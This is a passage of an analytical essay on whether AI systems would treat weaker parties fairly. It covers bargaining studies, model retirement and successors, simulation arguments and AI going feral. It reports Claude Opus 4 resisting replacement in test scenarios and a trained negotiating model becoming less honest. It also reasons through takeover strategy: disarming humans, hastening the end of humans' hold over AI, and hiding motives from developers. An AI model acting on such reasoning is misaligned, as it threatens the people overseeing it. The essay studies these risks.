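In Cleanup, when all five agents disliked having more than the others, two of them came to do most of the cleaning. In Harvest, a single agent that disliked having less than the others fined them when they took too much, and they learned to hold back, but the fines destroyed a great deal of the group's reward.

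Inequity aversion stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty for inequality. They think the penalty works as an early warning, because a selfish agent in Harvest gets its apples at once and the damage appears much later. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents learning what is good for them in the long run, rather than from any willingness to give something up.

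Researchers have since tried other preferences. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines a concern for fairness with social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much weight someone puts on other people's payoffs. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) studies agents whose preferences depend on their connections in a social network. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) drops the Fehr–Schmidt formula's requirement that agents can see one another's rewards.

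More concern for fairness doesn't always produce steadily fairer behaviour. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), agents playing the ultimatum game pursued both money and fairness. As fairness became more important to the agents, responders' strategies did not change consistently in one direction.

### Fair offers from agents that never change roles

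Agents can also learn to make fair offers without any built-in concern for fairness. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, had two simulated players repeat the ultimatum game many times. Each could offer or demand 30%, 50% or 80%. The players remembered what both had done in the previous round and learned separately how to propose and how to respond. Most offers and demands settled at 50% if the players learned slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. In a population of 50, the players eventually chose the fair strategy more than 80% of the time.

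It made little difference whether the players alternated roles, drew them at random or kept the same role throughout. Fairness came from responders who had enough patience to refuse. A responder who gets 30% in every round loses 0.3 by refusing once. If the proposer then raises its offer to half, the responder gains 0.2 in every later round. If each round is worth a fraction *d* of the one before, refusing pays when

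0.2*d* / (1 − *d*) > 0.3,

which requires *d* to be above 0.6. A less patient responder takes the 30%. This fits the earlier model with fixed roles, where fairness depended on accepters who stood firm.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) adds that these learners end up fairer than simulated players who copy successful neighbours. However, the weaker player in these games can always refuse, and the proposer has no alternative partner.

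### Language models trained on bargaining games

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests whether what language models have already learned about human fairness keeps them from becoming greedy when they are trained to bargain. In one of its games, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, hidden rock-paper-scissors hands decide which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1. The players exchange messages, and then each says how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their demands.

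If both players always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they always give all ten coins to the player who values them more, the average is 50. Each player can expect the better hand half the time, so a norm of giving way would raise both players' expected average from 27.5 to 50. A player with the worse hand gives up 5 by leaving its five coins to the other, who gains 50. The chance of reversal is 50%, well above the threshold *c* / (*b* + *c*) of about 9%.

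Models trained by self-play on their own rewards nevertheless became greedy and averaged 27.5. Piche and colleagues found the same tendency in several families of small models. The chance of role reversal was high enough, but ordinary training doesn't teach an agent that its generosity now will affect how its partner treats it later. Models trained on the sum of the rewards averaged 49.9, but they were generous to everyone. When they met greedy partners, they got 17.5 and their partners got 50.6.

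The researchers then used Advantage Alignment, which favours actions that help the partner when recent play has gone well for the agent, and actions that harm the partner when it has gone badly. Most of the resulting models cooperated with cooperative partners and retaliated against greedy ones. They averaged 41.6 with each other and lost only slightly to greedy partners, scoring 26.2 to the partners' 30.0. In two of the eight training runs, though, the models became greedy.

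In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a single language model to act as both buyer and seller, with each role earning its own profit. Before training, the five models they tested divided the gains from trade almost equally when both sides knew each other's price limits, with buyers getting 50 to 56%. The trained model pushed prices down when buying and up when selling, even though it had played both roles, and it was better at selling. When it bargained with itself, prices usually moved in the seller's favour. It also closed fewer deals, which in some conditions reduced the two sides' total gain by up to 14% of what was available.

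The trained seller also became less honest about its price limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model and gave it no memory of previous negotiations, so a buyer could not reward a seller for an earlier good deal. The result still shows that playing both roles isn't enough to make a policy fair.

### Models that rely on what they learned from people

Models without special training give mixed results. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) estimated inequity aversion in Google's small model Gemma-7B. Their estimate of *α*, the aversion to having less than one's partner, was 0.454, compared with about 0.6 to 1.0 for people. Their estimate of *β*, the aversion to having more, was 0.542, compared with about 0.2 to 0.3 for people. On these estimates, the model's inequity aversion would be stronger when it has more than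 its partner than when it has less, the reverse of the human pattern. The figure for *α* is doubtful, because a responder with that value should refuse anything below about 24% of the money, but Gemma accepted almost any positive offer.

Other models seem much less forgiving. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that four language models punished unfair divisions more often than people did. Their punishment jumped as soon as a division changed from 15–15 to 16–14, and it depended less on what punishing cost them than people's did. Their willingness to give up money may not mean much, since a model has no use for money in an experiment. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), however, models dividing goods often neglected equal allocations.

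It is also hard to tell generosity from poor bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) gave buyers and sellers strong or weak outside options and different amounts of time pressure. The models conceded more when their position was strong and less when it was weak. They were probably ignoring their positions rather than acting out of concern for the weaker side, because weak sellers also opened with extremely high prices. In a negotiation described in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), however, a supplier model that knew the purchaser's maximum price used this knowledge against the purchaser.

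According to *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that knew the other player was a copy of themselves did better when both had to make the same choice, but often worse when they had to take different roles. Two copies that reason identically may both insist on the better role or both give way.

### A partner that is always weaker

Taking turns evens out only the advantages that come with a role. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Some employees had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer; the median price was $12. Someone with Haiku who sold one item and bought another would end up about $5 worse off than with Opus, and would lose about $5 more if the roles were then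 reversed. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent apparently didn't notice their disadvantage.

Bargaining strength followed a similar pattern in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where the more capable of two models from the same family got more whether it was buying or selling. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models did better in both roles. These results show that two agents can have a chance of swapping roles without any chance of swapping bargaining strength. They don't show that the stronger agents would treat a weaker party badly in other circumstances, because the agents were supposed to get good prices for the people they represented.

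Self-play hides this difference, because an agent's copies are always about as capable as it is. A policy may learn to treat such partners fairly without meeting one that is weaker in every role. Conventions learned among copies also don't always work with others. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent by self-play on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances. The agent learned a style very different from human conventions. An agent trained on human games lost badly against six of these self-taught agents, but a single self-taught agent did no better than average against agents trained on human games.

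The retaliating models trained by Piche and colleagues hint at what might happen with weaker partners. They took some advantage of partners that always cooperated, averaging 44.9 to their partners' 37.1 in the coin game. The gap was wider, at 134 to 102.7, in a second game where the players divided hats, books and balls. These partners were weak only in that they never retaliated, and the results varied a lot between training runs. But the results are what one would expect if fairness depends on the partner being able to retaliate.

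Inequity aversion might work better when one agent is always ahead, because that agent is still penalized for having more. Hughes and colleagues tried a game in which one agent started with all the apples and could send some to a second agent that could not respond. Selfish agents kept everything, while agents that were averse to having more than the other often shared. This fairness came from the reward the researchers wrote, not from taking turns. They warn that such agents are easy to exploit, and that the mix of preferences in a group needs particular care in games where outcomes are unequal.

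A direct test would train one policy in both roles of an ultimatum game and a second policy only as the proposer. After training ends, each policy would play a partner that is clearly marked as a permanent responder and cannot refuse. If the first policy offers 45% to ordinary partners but 5% to the marked one, it has learned only to avoid refusals. If it still offers the marked partner 45% while the second policy offers 5%, playing both roles has produced fairness that extends to permanently weak partners. If both offer 45%, the fairness must have some other source, such as the human writing from which a language model learned.

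The marking matters because a policy that can't detect that its partner is powerless may be fair only by mistake. The test should also include a partner that looks ordinary but cannot refuse, to check whether the policy detects this without the marking. *Same Method, Different Task* points out that systems for training models in large multi-agent simulations already exist, and that adapting them to games with conflicting interests would be cheaper than building new ones.

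If a policy passes, the researchers should resume its training with the marked partner and reward it only for what it keeps. A proposer whose offers are never refused gets more reward each time it lowers its offer, so the number of rounds before the offer collapses would measure how long the proposer stays fair after fairness stops increasing its reward.

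## Retirement, successor models and hardware failure as AI counterparts of ageing

In self-play, an agent takes its turn in the weaker position because a programmer puts it there. An AI system stronger than everyone around it would need some other reason to expect to become weaker. Even the best hunter knows he may break an ankle and will grow old. An AI system doesn't age, but its developer can retire it, a more capable system can replace it, and its hardware can fail.

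Retirement, replacement by a successor and hardware failure do less lasting damage to an AI model than age and injury do to a person. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, store them for decades and run them on new machines.

### What each event takes away

When a developer withdraws a model and shuts down the running copies, the model can no longer influence anything or pursue whatever goals it had. But if the developer keeps the weights, the model remains as capable as it was on its last day. Old people, by contrast, get weaker while they go on living, and they need food and care throughout. A stored model needs only disk space, though it depends entirely on somebody choosing to run it again.

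An older model loses its relative position when a more capable one replaces it. It can still do everything it could do before, but people use the newer model instead. Developers don't always withdraw a model once they have replaced it. In September 2026, for example, Google was still serving its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, although it had released several newer ones. Developers can also train an old model further or give it more computing power, whereas a hunter's ageing can't be reversed.

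Loss of hardware is the closest counterpart of injury. A system that loses half its machines can run only half as many copies, but each copy is as capable as before. The loss is permanent only if every copy of the weights is gone. If three sites each hold a copy, and each has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. This protection disappears if one event, such as a war or an order from the company that owns the sites, affects all of them, as it does for hunters who all fail on the same day. Accidents should therefore be a much smaller threat to a well-copied AI than to a hunter, and the main remaining danger is that somebody will decide to delete it.

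### How quickly developers replace their models

Developers publish the dates on which they withdraw models. The following examples come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's shutdown schedule and Google's log of changes to its Gemini service, with the release date of Claude Opus 3 from a separate Anthropic announcement:

| Model | Release | End of general access for software developers | Time available |
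|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | under 4 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |

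Developers release more capable models faster than they retire old ones. Opus 4.1 was the newest Opus model for less than four of its twelve months in service. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within five months, and all three are still available.

An older model's work often passes directly to its successor. Google now sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash automatically. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it moved users' existing conversations to newer models.

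These dates show how soon a model is likely to have a successor, but they aren't examples of role reversal between AI and humans, because none of these models was ever in a stronger position than the company that retired it.

### What developers have promised

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it uses significantly internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their use and preferences when it retires them, but did not commit to acting on what they say. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models, and Anthropic took steps to provide both.

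The company went further when it retired Claude Opus 3. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model. Opus 3 also asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

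Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the original promises went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's schedule and Google's log contain no comparable promise. Both companies may still keep old weights, but an AI system that wanted to survive could not rely on that.

Even Anthropic's promise to store model weights is limited, since companies can fail and the promise doesn't cover running the models. In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025) argue that developers should avoid retiring models because retirement is at least partly irreversible and so much about the models is uncertain. A developer can restart an old model after ten years, but by then the people who worked with it will have found other ways to do their work.

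Anthropic's stated reasons for preserving models include users' attachment to them, the research value of old models, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences, and safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement. It strongly preferred to use ethical means, but it sometimes behaved in worrying ways when the scenario offered no other option.

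### The meta-golden rule

The best argument that succession restores the role-reversal pressure starts with the statistician I. J. Good's prediction from the 1960s, quoted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), that a machine much more intelligent than any human could design even better machines. If so, the first AI to surpass humans has more reason than any hereditary king to expect a superior. It will soon stand to its successor roughly as humans stand to it. It would therefore benefit from a norm that the strong spare those they have overtaken, and it can hardly count on that norm if it has just broken it. The AI can also be more confident of meeting a successor than of meeting an unknown civilization or the operator of a simulation, because it can see how quickly later systems replaced earlier ones.

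Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, credited Good with a rule that fits this argument. In another version of his 1993 essay, Vinge called it the "Meta-Golden Rule" and paraphrased it as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing about the rule in the 1960s, but he couldn't find where Good had published it and asked readers for help. He thought the idea wonderful but paradoxical, because it is hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

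The rule itself is much older than computers, since Seneca gave Roman slave owners almost exactly the same advice.

Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, proposes a principle called "recurprocity", from "recursive" and "reciprocity". A superintelligent AI that treats humans well may hope that its successor will treat it similarly, and it should also think ahead to the successors after that. Van Belle is highly confident in this principle but acknowledges that no empirical evidence supports it. He is equally confident that such an AI would put its own needs above those of humans, and he doubts that it would feel any special duty to humans for having created it.

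At present the rule gives people a more direct reason to treat AI well than it gives AI to treat people well, because humans are still in the stronger position and have some reason to think they may lose it. Van Belle suggests that a future AI may judge humanity partly by how people behaved while developing AI. But people who treat AI well for this reason face the same difficulty as an AI that spares humans, since whoever is stronger later may not care how they behaved.

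### Why a successor would reward its predecessor

To see what the link condition requires, imagine a line of AI systems. Each holds power for a while, until a stronger one overtakes it. While in power, a system can spare those it has overtaken at a cost of *c*. If its own successor later spares it, it gains *b*. Let *s* be the chance that a stronger successor arrives and follows this rule: spare your predecessor only if it spared those before it. Keeping the norm then pays if

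*sb* > *c*.

With *b* = 9 and *c* = 1, *s* needs to be only a little over 11%, so an AI could have a selfish reason to keep the norm even if it was far from sure of having a successor.

The successor gains nothing from its predecessor's past kindness, and the predecessor is now too weak to reward or punish it. So the successor has a selfish reason to follow the rule only if it expects a still stronger system to judge it in the same way. The line can keep the norm if each system expects the next one to do so. But if every system expects its successor to discard it however it behaves, each does best to discard its own predecessor, and that arrangement is just as stable. As in Binmore's repeated games, self-interest doesn't determine which arrangement comes about.

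The norm also depends on the line of systems having no foreseeable end. A system that knows it is the last has no reason to spare anyone. Its predecessor can foresee this and so has no reason either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier system. Some AI might well come to believe it was the last, for example because it was close to the physical limits of computing or could stop anyone from building a rival. Preventing rivals might also take fewer resources than sparing humans, just as a planter who feared a revolt might find patrols cheaper than decent treatment.

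AI systems have one advantage over the young man on the bus, because a successor might have complete records of how its predecessor behaved, or might even have been trained on them. The successor could then reward a predecessor that had spared others, but the records wouldn't give it a reason to do so.

### Whether the norm would cover humans

Even if AI systems did protect their predecessors, an AI that was replaced would lose power to a stronger AI, not to humans. Similarly, a baron who fears the king has reason to want kings to treat barons well, but he need not treat his peasants well unless the king cares about them.

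Suppose that each system gives up 1 by sparing overtaken AI systems and another 3 by sparing humans as well. If *b* is 9 and *s* is 0.8, the expected benefit of the norm is 7.2, so each system gains 3.2 from a norm that covers both and 6.2 from one that covers only AI. The broader norm could last if each system expected its successor to punish any mistreatment of humans. But each system would gain 3 if they all switched to the narrower norm, and they could probably tell humans from AI easily.

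*The Beginning and the End* (2013) describes what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the Tin rule, under which people treat their superiors as they would like to be treated and their inferiors however they please. Under the Kin rule, people treat close relatives well and everyone else however they please. An AI that spared only earlier AI systems would be following something close to the Kin rule.

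A defender of the meta-golden rule could reply that the first AI to surpass humans will have mostly humans below it, so its treatment of them will be the best evidence of how it treats the weak. This reply has some merit, but such an AI could also show kindness to weaker AI systems. Anthropic alone had retired 20 versions of its models by the end of November 2026, and restarting them all would take far fewer resources than leaving humans the land and energy they need.

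If some people merged with machines, it might become harder to tell humans from AI, and therefore harder to apply a narrow norm. Van Belle also suggests that an AI might preserve humans because they have experiences it cannot reproduce. That is a reason to keep some humans alive, but not necessarily to treat them fairly, and it doesn't depend on the AI ever becoming weak.

### Successors with the same goals

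An old man who loses his strength still needs to eat, even if his children share his values. But an AI may care only about whether its goals succeed, and then a stronger successor with the same goals is an improvement. Claude Opus 4 objected to being replaced, especially when the new model did not share its values. In its retirement interview, Opus 3 hoped that its "spark" would endure in some form in future models. These remarks are weak evidence of what a model wants, and Anthropic warns that the context of an interview can bias the answers, but they do show that what replacement means can depend on the successor.

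If a successor will pursue a share *g* of what its predecessor wanted anyway, protection is worth only (1 − *g*)*b* to the predecessor. With *b* = 9, *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.8, the norm is no longer worthwhile for the predecessor once *g* exceeds about 86%. An AI that designs its own successor may be able to raise *g* above that level. Its position would then be something like that of a nobleman whose heir inherits the estate, secure even though it would no longer be the strongest system.

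The meta-golden rule is therefore most relevant to an AI that expects a stronger successor but can't prevent it or control its goals. Today's models are in that position because their developers decide when to replace them and how to train the replacements. But these models don't have power over humans, and an AI that did might be able to make those decisions itself.

Developers are also trying to make their models less troubled by replacement, which Anthropic describes as part of the answer to the behaviour it saw in Opus 4. Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that older Claude models are often strongly averse to retirement and that newer ones are much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Whatever the cause, a model that really doesn't mind retirement has little to gain from a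 norm that protects retired models. It is probably less likely to resist shutdown, but it also has less selfish reason to spare the weak in the hope that a successor will spare it.

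## What pressure remains on an AI certain of lasting superiority over humans

An AI that chose its successors' goals would have little to fear from them. Suppose it also has power over humans and is certain it always will. It then assigns zero probability to a reversal of roles, so the role-reversal argument gives it no reason for restraint, however little it would lose by showing restraint.

An AI that is only almost certain is in a different position. Leaving humans the Earth might take a tiny part of what it could eventually control, while losing power to someone hostile might cost it everything. If the benefit *b* is 999 and the cost *c* is 1, a chance of reversal just above 0.1% is enough. But this assumes that keeping the norm turns no chance of protection into certain protection. The threshold rises quickly if the link is weaker:

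| Rise in the chance of protection from keeping the norm | Threshold if *b* = 9 | Threshold if *b* = 999 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 points | 53% | 1% |
| 1 point | 92% | 9% |
| None | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

The AI can also satisfy a power it fears and still mistreat humans, if that power cares only about how the AI treats other AI systems.

### Needing people and misjudging them

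For some time after AI systems surpass people at most work, they will probably still need people to run power stations, make chips and repair data centres. During that time, an AI has a strong reason to behave well, because the people who keep it running can see how it behaves and may switch it off. However, it could still mistreat everyone else if these people did not object. This reason to behave well also ends when machines can do the work, so the AI has a reason to make that happen sooner.

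An AI may also be wrong about its own strength. If one in 500 of its most confident judgements is mistaken, it should put its chance of reversal at about 0.2%. This is twice the threshold in the example, so one condition holds. The other holds too, because the AI could hardly leave humans out of the norm if they might regain control, remember how it had treated them and judge it.

However, the AI can change humans' chance of regaining power. Suppose that if they regained it, the AI would lose 1,000 units of utility if it had treated them badly and 100 if it had treated them well. Treating them well takes 1 unit and leaves them a 2% chance, so the AI expects to lose 1 + 2 = 3 units. If it treated them badly and the chance stayed at 2%, it would expect to lose 20, and fairness would be the better policy. But if it treats them badly and can use 1 unit to disarm them, cutting their chance to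 0.01%, it expects to lose only 1.1.

The AI would then be like a slave plantation owner for whom armed patrols cost less than decent treatment. Treating humans fairly may even make them more likely to regain power, because people with freedom and resources are better able to organise.

### Rivals and unknown civilizations

A rival might one day overpower the strongest AI and judge it by its record. But as with successor models, the rival could insist on decent treatment for weaker AI systems and ignore humans. Humans would be safer if a rival cared about them or needed their help, but only while the AI systems stayed divided.

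The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) extends the argument to unseen powers. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, he argues that there is probably a "cosmic host" of one or more beings far more powerful than humans, such as advanced civilizations, the operators of a simulation, or gods. He thinks these beings may share norms, and that people have both moral and selfish reasons to build AI that respects those norms. The host might influence even an AI it could not reach. The AI would have a reason to follow the host's norms if it cared about events elsewhere and expected the host to predict its behaviour and respond to it there.

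*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) lists five assumptions that this argument needs. The civilizations have to be rational, able to coordinate, and interested in what happens across the universe. Their preferences have to give others a reason to comply, and an AI has to be able to discover those preferences. If each assumption had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%. That is well above 0.1%, so the argument does not fail just because it is speculative.

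But the link is weaker than the 3% suggests. According to the same essay, advanced civilizations might hide, lie dormant or take no interest in others. Signals between them could take thousands of years, and they might be able to verify behaviour only where their territories meet, so an AI's treatment of humans deep inside its territory would be hard to check.

The more serious problem is that cosmic norms might not protect humans. Bostrom does not claim that they would, and he mentions that more powerful civilizations might have more say in setting them. He also suggests that the cosmic host may care less about a new AI's goals than about whether it cooperates and is content with limited resources. If the host consists mostly of AI systems that escaped their makers' control and share a goal, it might even prefer the next AI to escape too.

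### Being unsure whether the world is real

Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003) contains a version of the role-reversal argument that applies to any agent, however powerful. An advanced civilization could run enormous numbers of detailed simulations of its ancestors. Unless almost no civilizations get that far, or almost none want to do this, most people with experiences like ours are living in simulations. Their simulators may be simulated too. Since nobody can be sure of being unsimulated, everybody has to consider that someone more powerful may reward or punish them. Even an unsimulated civilization therefore has a reason to behave ethically, which Bostrom says would strengthen everyone else's reason to do so.

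Here, *q* stays above zero no matter how strong the AI becomes. But Bostrom says only that the rewards would "perhaps" depend on morality. If unknown simulators are as likely to punish kindness to humans as to reward it, there is no link between how the AI treats humans and how the simulators treat the AI.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI*, tries to supply one. He proposes that if humans succeed in building a safe superintelligence, they should simulate many worlds in which an AI has just taken over. Any simulated AI that leaves the humans on its Earth alone gets ten real planets. An AI that takes over in reality cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Sparing humans costs it one planet if its world is real and brings it ten if its world is simulated. If *p* is the chance that its world is simulated, sparing them pays when

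10*p* > 1 − *p*,

which requires *p* to be above 1/11, or about 9%. This is the role-reversal threshold with *b* = 10 and *c* = 1.

The chance could easily be higher than that. Suppose only one civilization in a hundred keeps control of its AI, but that civilization runs 1,000 simulations. There are then 1,000 simulated takeovers for every 99 real ones, so an AI that has just taken over should think there is a 91% chance that its world is simulated.

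Matolcsi's simulators reward an AI specifically for sparing humans, which addresses both link and coverage. But they ask for very little. Matolcsi accepts that the AI might still kill a great many people if that helped it win. He also accepts that the AI's real loss from sparing humans may be time, if it would otherwise use up the Earth to build its first space probes. He cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach. That is only about one part in five billion of the reachable universe, so he thinks a successful civilization would have enough resources to offer more than ten planets.

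It is less clear that the civilization would hand over the planets. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Wei Dai objects that nothing people do today can bind their descendants. Matolcsi worries that once he and his friends are safe, ten planets will seem too much to give up for a bargain he no longer needs. Binmore made the same complaint about Rawls, that people who turn out lucky have no reason to keep the agreement. One reply is that an AI would put the chance of receiving the planets at about half and still accept. At those odds the reward is worth five planets on average, and the threshold rises to 17%.

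Other simulators might reward something else. Another commenter suggests that an AI that took over could run its own simulations and reward its younger self for ignoring humans. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, sees no particular reason for simulators to reward kindness to humans. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 12% chance that its simulators will give it ten planets for sparing humans, and a 5% chance that they will give it ten for not sparing them. Sparing humans then gains it 0.7 planets on average but loses it 0.83. Matolcsi thinks that humans would be the most obvious simulators and could offer larger rewards than most others. Nobody knows enough about possible simulators to settle this.

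Matolcsi adds the condition that the AI must alter itself never to harm humans before it can find out whether its world is real. Otherwise it could check first, and the pressure would disappear if the world turned out to be real. Bostrom similarly writes that some of humanity's selfish reasons for following moral norms may depend on uncertainty like that behind a veil of ignorance, which a better-informed humanity might no longer have.

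### Terms between unequal powers

A more hopeful argument applies even if the AI never becomes weak. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and find rodents more easily, and they seem to keep other predators away. Humans could probably exterminate many kinds of jellyfish, but find it easier to swim somewhere else. Destroying the weak takes effort. Greater power reduces that effort, but it also makes it easier to avoid the weak or trade with them. Superior power alone is therefore not enough to predict what an AI would do.

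Peaceful arrangements between a stronger and a weaker side last only while the weaker side is useful or out of the way. People protect bees because pollination is hard to replace. They have wiped out rainforest species without hostility, because they wanted the land. Boudry and Friederich report in *The Selfish Machine?* that humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the world's mammals by weight. Livestock are numerous because they are useful, but their usefulness has not led people to treat them fairly.

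### Domesticated and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich mainly ask whether evolution would make AI selfish. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* argues that it would, because companies and countries will compete by using whatever AI is most effective. AI systems already meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ from one another, later systems inherit features from earlier ones, and some do better than others.

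Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet these conditions too, yet most dogs are friendly. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and people often kill dogs that attack humans. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but an intelligent breeder can select for almost anything. AI is still domesticated in this sense, because people decide which systems to develop, copy and release. Competition between developers need not make AI selfish, just as competition between airlines has not made flying more dangerous. They add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army might breed it to kill.

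They agree with the earlier paper on one point, that selection could well make AI systems selfish and domineering if the systems "go feral", copying themselves without human control and competing for resources.

While AI is domesticated, humans choose which systems are copied, so being fair to humans can help a system spread, however likely or unlikely it is to trade places with them. This pressure ends once an AI has permanent power over humans, because humans no longer decide whether it is copied. Boudry and Friederich think such an AI would probably plan its own development rather than leave it to blind competition. Its development would then depend largely on the goals it had when it took over.

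Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter essay on the same argument, notes that dogs still sometimes bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He means this as a warning about self-preservation, but it also shows that a trait can survive long after selection has turned against it.

### Human kindness as an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about humans. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book, offers a guess about how human empathy arose. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of someone else's. The model was never fully separate from their own feelings, which is why people wince when someone drops a rock on his toe. Friendship, romantic love and family love later blurred into a general kindness, because our ancestors could not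 yet reason explicitly about whom it was worth helping.

An AI does not start with a humanlike brain that it can use in this way. It has to learn about people as something unlike itself, and it can learn that a stubbed toe hurts without feeling anything. Yudkowsky and Soares would be sad but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about beings like us. They think such concern is much less likely to arise spontaneously in an AI trained to predict human text and solve artificial problems.

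Binmore thinks people first learned to imagine their own bad luck and then applied this skill to others, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think people modelled others first and themselves later. Little direct evidence supports either account. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, empathy depends on resemblance, as Tocqueville believed, and an AI could lack it even if its position were insecure.

### Where a value comes from and whether it lasts

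A value can outlast the circumstances that produced it. A shopkeeper may learn to be honest because dishonest shopkeepers lose their customers, and she may stay honest after she sells the shop and has no customers to lose. Similarly, many people oppose cruelty to animals although they will never be animals themselves.

An AI might value fairness without ever having been weak, because it learned the value from human writing or because its developers trained it to be fair. An AI with no chance of losing its superiority will therefore not necessarily treat humans badly. Whether it treats them well depends on whether training produces a real concern for humans, and on whether that concern lasts once nobody can enforce fair treatment.

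Training could fail to make an AI care about fairness. Human writing contains cruelty as well as fairness, and a system can predict what a fair person would say without caring about fairness. Boudry and Friederich accept that an already somewhat selfish AI might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its motives. Such an AI would behave just as a fair one does while it still depends on its developers.

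There is a little evidence about how firmly current models hold such values. *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* describes a project that wrote "constitutions" for language models by simulating a vote among six ethical positions. One position represented the norms of a cosmic host, and its share of the vote varied from 0% to 90%. *What can we say about the cosmic host* reports early results in which the models kept returning to human-centred views, which the constitutions did not easily change. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports later tests in which, without a constitution, Claude Opus 4.5 was strongly human-centred and a later version was much less so. A model's outlook may therefore resist instructions but still change when its developers train a new version. The tests used hypothetical questions and measured how human-centred the models were, which is not the same as how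 fair they were.

It is also uncertain whether human values can outlast the conditions that produced them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Christian belief in the equality of souls played an important part in ending slavery. They point out that hardly any society has yet shown that it can keep believing in equality for a century or two without such a religion.

Competition could remove fairness from AI far faster than from people. If being fair to humans makes a feral AI 1% less successful at copying itself in each round, the ratio of fair to unfair copies halves every 69 rounds. At the same disadvantage, this halving would take about 1,700 years in humans, with generations of 25 years, and about ten weeks in AIs that copy themselves once a day.

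An AI that cared about humans and controlled its own development could avoid losing that concern. It would have a reason to do so, because a later version that did not care would do worse by its present standards. *What can we say about the cosmic host* describes research in which the philosopher Gallow gave model agents random preferences and found a modest tendency to avoid changes in what they wanted. The same tendency would make an AI that did not care about humans less likely to start caring.
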